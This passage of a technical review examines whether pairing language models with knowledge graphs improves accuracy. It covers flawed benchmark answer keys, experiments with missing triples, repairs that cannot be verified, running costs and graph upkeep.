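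General evidence about people working with AI counts against expecting much from a reader's check. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decisions than in creative work, and more likely when the AI alone was better than the person alone. Both findings are relevant here because accepting or rejecting an answer is a decision, and people mostly consult a system like this on subjects they know less about than it does.

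However, the meta-analysis covers many kinds of collaboration, and a graph path has an advantage over most AI advice because a reader can look up each triple. Scaraggi and colleagues argue that symbols that both people and machines can interpret would make human-AI teams work better, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

An experiment on graph paths would need to show people the same answers with no path, with a supporting path where one exists, and with a valid path that doesn't support the answer. It would also need to count the mistakes readers catch and the correct answers they reject. The third condition matters most, because a reader who checks only that the triples are real will accept the path.

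## What the graph adds to accuracy, and what gaps and upkeep cost

Most claims that a knowledge graph makes a language model more accurate rest on WebQSP and CWQ, and about half of the questions in those two sets are faulty.

### Faulty answer keys

*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* reports a manual check of more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 datasets used to test systems with knowledge graphs. On average, 57% were correct, with WebQSP at 52% and CWQ at 49.3%. The samples were small (100 questions from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from each of the others), so the WebQSP figure could be off by ten points in either direction, but even 62% would be poor for a test set.

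The faults are of several kinds:

- **Wrong answers.** The key to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005.
- **Outdated answers.** The key to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- **Incomplete answers.** A question about American actresses known for a film they starred in accepts only Lindsay Lohan.
- **Ambiguous questions.** "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, one in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, or several athletes.
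- **Questions with no factual answer.** One asks what to do in Atlanta today with kids.

Scoring programs also introduce errors when they compare spelling. The answer key for "What is the Australian dollar called?" lists "AUD", so the reply "Australian dollar" counts as wrong. The dataset with the fewest errors, FreebaseQA, was 98.7% correct but too easy to be very useful, since GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions without a graph.

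Freebase no longer takes updates, so a system that looks up Peru's president there will probably return Humala and be marked correct on WebQSP, while a model that names the current president is marked wrong. Some of the accuracy that a graph seems to add on this benchmark may therefore come from matching an outdated database.

Search-on-Graph-R1 has one of the top scores on WebQSP, 91.7. If only 52% of the questions are sound, about 40 of those points must have come from faulty ones. Some of those points are valid, because an incomplete answer key can still contain the answer a system gave. But a system trained on WebQSP's own training questions can also learn the habits of the people who wrote the key. A lead of one or two points on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

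Many questions also lack a reference path to score the displayed reasoning against. According to *Less but Sufficient* (2026), the annotated path is empty for 125 of 1,628 WebQSP test questions (8%) and 787 of 3,531 CWQ test questions (22%).

### KGQAGen-10k

The researchers who ran the audit also built a replacement from Wikidata, called KGQAGen-10k.

1. A program takes a starting entity, such as Nobel Prize, from a list of important Wikipedia articles and samples about 15 of its neighbours in the graph.
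2. GPT-4.1 judges whether the triples can support a clear question that needs at least two hops. If they can't, it names entities to explore, and the program fetches more triples around them.
3. GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answers, a minimal set of supporting triples and a SPARQL query.
4. A program runs the query on Wikidata. If the result doesn't match the answers, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the query, up to three times. The program discards the question if they still disagree.

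This left 10,787 of 15,451 questions. People checked 300 of these by hand and found 289 (96%) correct. The hand check matters because a query that doesn't match the question can still return the answer the model expected, as with the query that gave Apollo 11's launch date for its landing. The set also favours graphs somewhat, since Wikidata contains the answer to every question by construction.

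The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,079 test questions. GPT-4o-mini judged any answer that didn't match the key exactly.

| What the model received | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 12.3 | 54.2 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 27.3 | – |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | – | 59.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | – | 59.9 |
| Plan-on-Graph | – | 60.2 |
| The question and its supporting triples | 73.8 | 84.9 |

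GPT-4o gained 31 points when given exactly the right triples. The best graph system raised its score by six points, about a fifth of that. GPT-4.1, a newer model, scored 57.0 with no graph, so upgrading the model alone gained half as many points as adding the best graph system. With the right triples, even Llama 2, a weak model, beat every larger model that had only the question.

### Newer models with and without a graph

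El Khatib and Difallah tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on WebQSP and CWQ in September 2026, scoring them by Hits@1. They ran each model alone and in two graph systems, Think-on-Graph and their own Explore-over-Graph. They also repeated the test after deleting 40% of the triples each question needs.

| Model and questions | No graph | Think-on-Graph, full graph | Think-on-Graph, 40% deleted | Explore-over-Graph, full graph | Explore-over-Graph, 40% deleted |
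|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

A complete graph still adds 4 to 15 points of accuracy, though these gains are on the question sets with faulty answer keys. With 40% of the needed triples missing, Think-on-Graph did slightly worse on WebQSP than either language model did alone.

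How much a graph helps depends mostly on whether the model already knows the facts in it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, gave four OpenAI models medical exam questions and access to PrimeKG, a public medical graph. No score rose or fell by more than 3.4 points. GPT-5.2 got 92.7% right alone and 92.0% with an agent that queried the graph, although 82% of the agent's queries returned something. The negative result is credible because Mandarapu and Kunkunuru develop the graph database they tested, so they had an interest in showing that it helped.

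They then invented drugs and diseases that could not have appeared in any model's training data. On four-option questions about these, the models scored 21 to 23% alone, about what guessing would give, and 99 to 100% with the graph. A third test mixed textbook facts with invented ones. Without the graph, every model scored 100% on the textbook facts and 22 to 32% on the invented ones. With the graph, scores on the invented facts rose to 100%.

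Two other results from the study show that perfect accuracy did not require the pairing. A simple program with no language model, running a lookup that someone had coded in advance, also got 100% on both kinds of fact. The models again scored 100% when the researchers put a text containing the invented fact in the prompt, with no graph. The models had lacked only the fact, and a paragraph supplied it as well as a triple did. The graph's advantage there was that it needed 40 model calls instead of 80, because the model extracted each fact once and the program answered later questions about it without calling the model.

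Models can sometimes answer questions about new facts correctly on their own. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, and the models named the right drug about 84% of the time without a graph. Drug names follow conventions, so a name ending in "-trelvir" suggests a treatment for COVID. The models consistently failed on only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no clue to the rare blood cancer it treats.

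Newer models also learn the answers to old test questions. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, tested three Qwen models, each trained on more recent data than the last, on film questions from March 2024. Without outside help, the models got 24%, 34% and 44% right. A graph system that uses a newer model can therefore appear to improve while its graph contributes less.

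To avoid this, the test uses questions that a model wrote from recent scientific papers. On questions about AI research, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 38% alone, 44% with retrieved passages, and 49% with both passages and triples, but only 28% with just the triples next to the question's entities. The best system, which searches the text and the graph together, reached 76%, but one earlier paper introduced both that system and the program that extracted the test's graph.

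Prompt differences can also distort comparisons between models with and without a graph. Canedo told the models to use only the provided facts when they had a graph, but let them use their memory when they had none. This made the graph appear to hurt performance on three- and four-hop questions, a result Canedo later retracted. With no facts in the prompt, the strict instruction alone cut F1 from 0.299 to 0.035. When models could use their memory in both conditions, adding the correct triples raised F1 from 0.299 to 0.627. This gain is a best case because Canedo chose the triples using the query that gives the answer. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a June survey, reports that the field still has no agreed standard for separating the graph's contribution from the model's.

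### Where the missing triple was

Some triples matter much more than others, but deleting 40% of the needed triples gives only a single average score. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deleted 30% of the triples supplied with each KGQAGen-10k question, varying which ones.

Deleting about 30% of the six-triple Oscar graph removes two triples. If the deletion is near the answer, it removes the two that mention Spielberg, so his name disappears from the prompt and the model has to recall it. A deletion near the starting point removes the two *winner* triples but leaves Spielberg and his nationality. A model can still answer correctly by picking him as the only American in the list, but no path supports the answer because nothing connects him to the Oscar.

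In the experiment, deletions near the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points across all 13 systems. Deletions near the starting point lowered it by at most 4.2 points, and several systems improved. One older trained network's score rose by 24 points, probably because it had fewer distracting triples. Losses from deletions near the answer were largest on questions with several answers, averaging 30 points, compared with 14 on questions with one answer.

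Wang and colleagues also found that agents can lower scores when the relevant graph is small. The open model Qwen2.5 7B scored 85.3 when it read all the triples as text. Three agent systems built on the same model, including Think-on-Graph, scored between 79.5 and 81.7.

### Repairs that nobody can verify

A system can also try to fill the gap, as Generate-on-Graph (2024) does by having the language model write the missing triple from what it learned in training. The model may invent a false triple, so a cautious developer might accept only triples they can confirm in a document.

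Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, tested that safeguard in June. They deleted 20% or 40% of the triples needed to answer WebQSP and CWQ questions, so they knew the correct repairs. They then searched 6,040 full Wikipedia articles for passages supporting the repairs that were correct, and found none for between 76 and 96% of them.

This is because few passages state a whole database fact. An article may name one entity in one section and the other in the next, and Freebase's nameless nodes never appear in text. Sometimes both names appear, but in a passage about something else. For the triple (English, spoken in, Cyprus), the search found only a mention of "James II of Cyprus". Kang and colleagues didn't combine evidence from several passages or search the wider web, which might confirm more triples.

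Their own system, TGComplete, looks for a passage first, takes the missing entity from it, and leaves the gap open if the evidence is weak. The table compares the two systems with 40% of the needed triples deleted.

| | Generate-on-Graph, CWQ | TGComplete, CWQ | Generate-on-Graph, WebQSP | TGComplete, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Added triples that match a deleted one | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
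| Rejected triples that were correct | none rejected | 24.4% | none rejected | 50.2% |
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

This creates a trade-off between accuracy and provenance. Requiring a supporting passage for every repair discards true facts, and on WebQSP half of the repairs TGComplete rejected were correct. A system that accepts every repair fills its displayed paths with unsourced triples, most of which are wrong.

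The last row doesn't show the problem, because none of the differences in correct answers is statistically significant. Between 91 and 97% of the correct answers did not depend on any repair that lacked a supporting passage. Some followed from triples still in the graph, and 12 to 31% came straight from the model's memory. The policy therefore barely affects accuracy, but it affects whether a reader can trust the path. The strict policy is better for explanation, because a reader who sees a gap knows what to look up. But it didn't make whole answers easier to check. Two people tried to verify 120 answers without knowing which system had produced them, and succeeded for only 6.7% of TGComplete's and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's.

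### Repairs from patterns in the graph

Explore-over-Graph finds likely repairs in the graph itself. It first estimates which relations an entity ought to have from others of the same type. For an entity of type t, the score of relation r is

score(r) = F(t, r) / Σₖ F(t, k)

where F(t, r) counts how often entities of type t have relation r, and the sum runs over all relations. If the people in a film graph have 1,000 triples between them and 150 are about nationality, *nationality* scores 0.15. The program can then suggest that relation for Spielberg even if his own triple is missing. An embedding ranks the possible countries, and the language model picks one.

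With 80% of the needed triples missing, a model kept the right first relation in 77.0% of cases when it saw both an entity's remaining relations and those suggested by the statistics, compared with 10.5% when it saw only the remaining relations.

The answers are less robust to missing triples. With GPT-3.5, Explore-over-Graph scored 83.7 on WebQSP using the full graph but 72.3 when 80% of the needed triples were missing, which is below GPT-3.5's score without a graph. On CWQ, it fell to 48.7 with the same share missing, while GPT-3.5 alone scored 54.1.

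Systems that write formal queries lose more accuracy when triples are missing, because a query returns nothing if one triple it needs is absent. ChatKBQA, a model trained to write such queries, was among the best systems on the full graph, but its score on CWQ fell from 76.5 to 39.3 with 40% of triples missing.

### Running costs

Most of the cost and delay of a paired system comes from calling the language model. Explore-over-Graph takes about 12 seconds per question, and the model accounts for 85% of that time. *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (2025) also found that the number of calls determines most of the delay.

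Gaps in the graph can increase token use, because an agent that hits a dead end keeps searching. When triples were missing, Plan-on-Graph used 8,409 tokens per WebQSP question and 11,191 per CWQ question, while Explore-over-Graph used 5,634 and 8,770, or 33% and 22% fewer. With the full graph, Explore-over-Graph used the model only slightly less than Plan-on-Graph did.

Other designs vary widely in the calls, money and time they need per question. TGComplete averages 5.8 calls. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes a system that needs only one, and reports that global search in Microsoft's GraphRAG makes about 196 and takes 42.8 seconds. *DOTRAG* (2026) compares two systems that follow paths through a graph of academic papers. One cost $3.99 per 1,000 questions and took 13 seconds per question, while the other, HopRAG, cost $11.21 and took 157 seconds. On denser graphs, PathRAG took more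 than 20 minutes per question.

### Building the graph and keeping it current

Upkeep costs have contributed to a decline in symbolic AI before. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules that engineers had gathered from human specialists. Kautz dates the second "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, from 1988 to 2011. His first explanation is that expert systems "proved costly to maintain", but he also blames the collapse of the market for specialized AI workstations and the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project.

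Someone has to keep a knowledge graph current too. WebQSP's question about Peru shows what happens when nobody does.

Language models are often said to now do the work that made expert systems expensive, and the prices support this for building a graph. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted a graph from scientific papers for about $200 per 1,000 papers, in two to three hours. Checking the triples added roughly 1% to the cost. Two of the three checks were ordinary programs, and a cheaper model did the third for about $3 in total.

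*BizSage* (2026) reports a one-off cost of about $7,300 to build a graph of business research going back to the 1920s. Its developers used GPT-4o because GPT-5.5 was too expensive for the whole collection, and the small model Qwen3 8B gave unstable extractions whose errors multiplied when the program merged them. Cost also depends on the method. To process one paragraph, Microsoft's GraphRAG uses about 115,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, while *Wikontic* (2025), which builds graphs that follow Wikidata's ontology, uses 12,687 and 881. Indexing can also be slow. HippoRAG took 28 hours to index Kang and colleagues' 6,040 articles.

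Upkeep is harder than extraction. BizSage's developers can update their graph by adding each new paper, because a new paper doesn't change what an old one reported. In a graph of office-holders, a person or program must also notice that Humala has left office and close or date the old triple. A model can propose that change cheaply, but a person still has to decide which source to believe when two disagree, and none of these prices includes that work.

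Extraction also misses facts. On a test with known facts, Lin and colleagues' extractor recovered 71% of them and Microsoft's GraphRAG 47%, so a graph built cheaply by extraction may still lack many triples.

### Neural, symbolic and paired systems compared

| | Language model alone | Graph and program, no model | Language model with a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4o: 54% on KGQAGen-10k. 22 to 32% on invented medical facts | 100% on textbook and invented facts | GPT-4o: 59 to 60% on KGQAGen-10k, 85% with exactly the right triples. 100% on invented facts |
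| Coverage | Any question, but only facts that training supplied or a name gives away | Only facts in the graph, and only questions that someone has prepared for | Questions in ordinary language. With 40% of needed triples missing, sometimes no better than the model alone |
| Checkability | No triples to check | Every step | Good for triples in the graph. Poor for repairs, since 76 to 96% of the correct ones had no supporting passage |
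| Upkeep | None for the user, but the facts age until developers retrain the model | Someone must keep every fact and query current | The same work on the facts, plus anything from one model call per question to about 196 |

Pairing a language model with a knowledge graph is the obvious choice when people ask about private or very recent facts in their own words and somebody is already responsible for keeping those facts correct, as with a hospital's own drug list. If the questions always take the same few forms, a program with no language model is cheaper and easier to check. For well-known public facts, a strong model will usually be right without the graph, and the main reason to maintain one is to let people check the model's answers.
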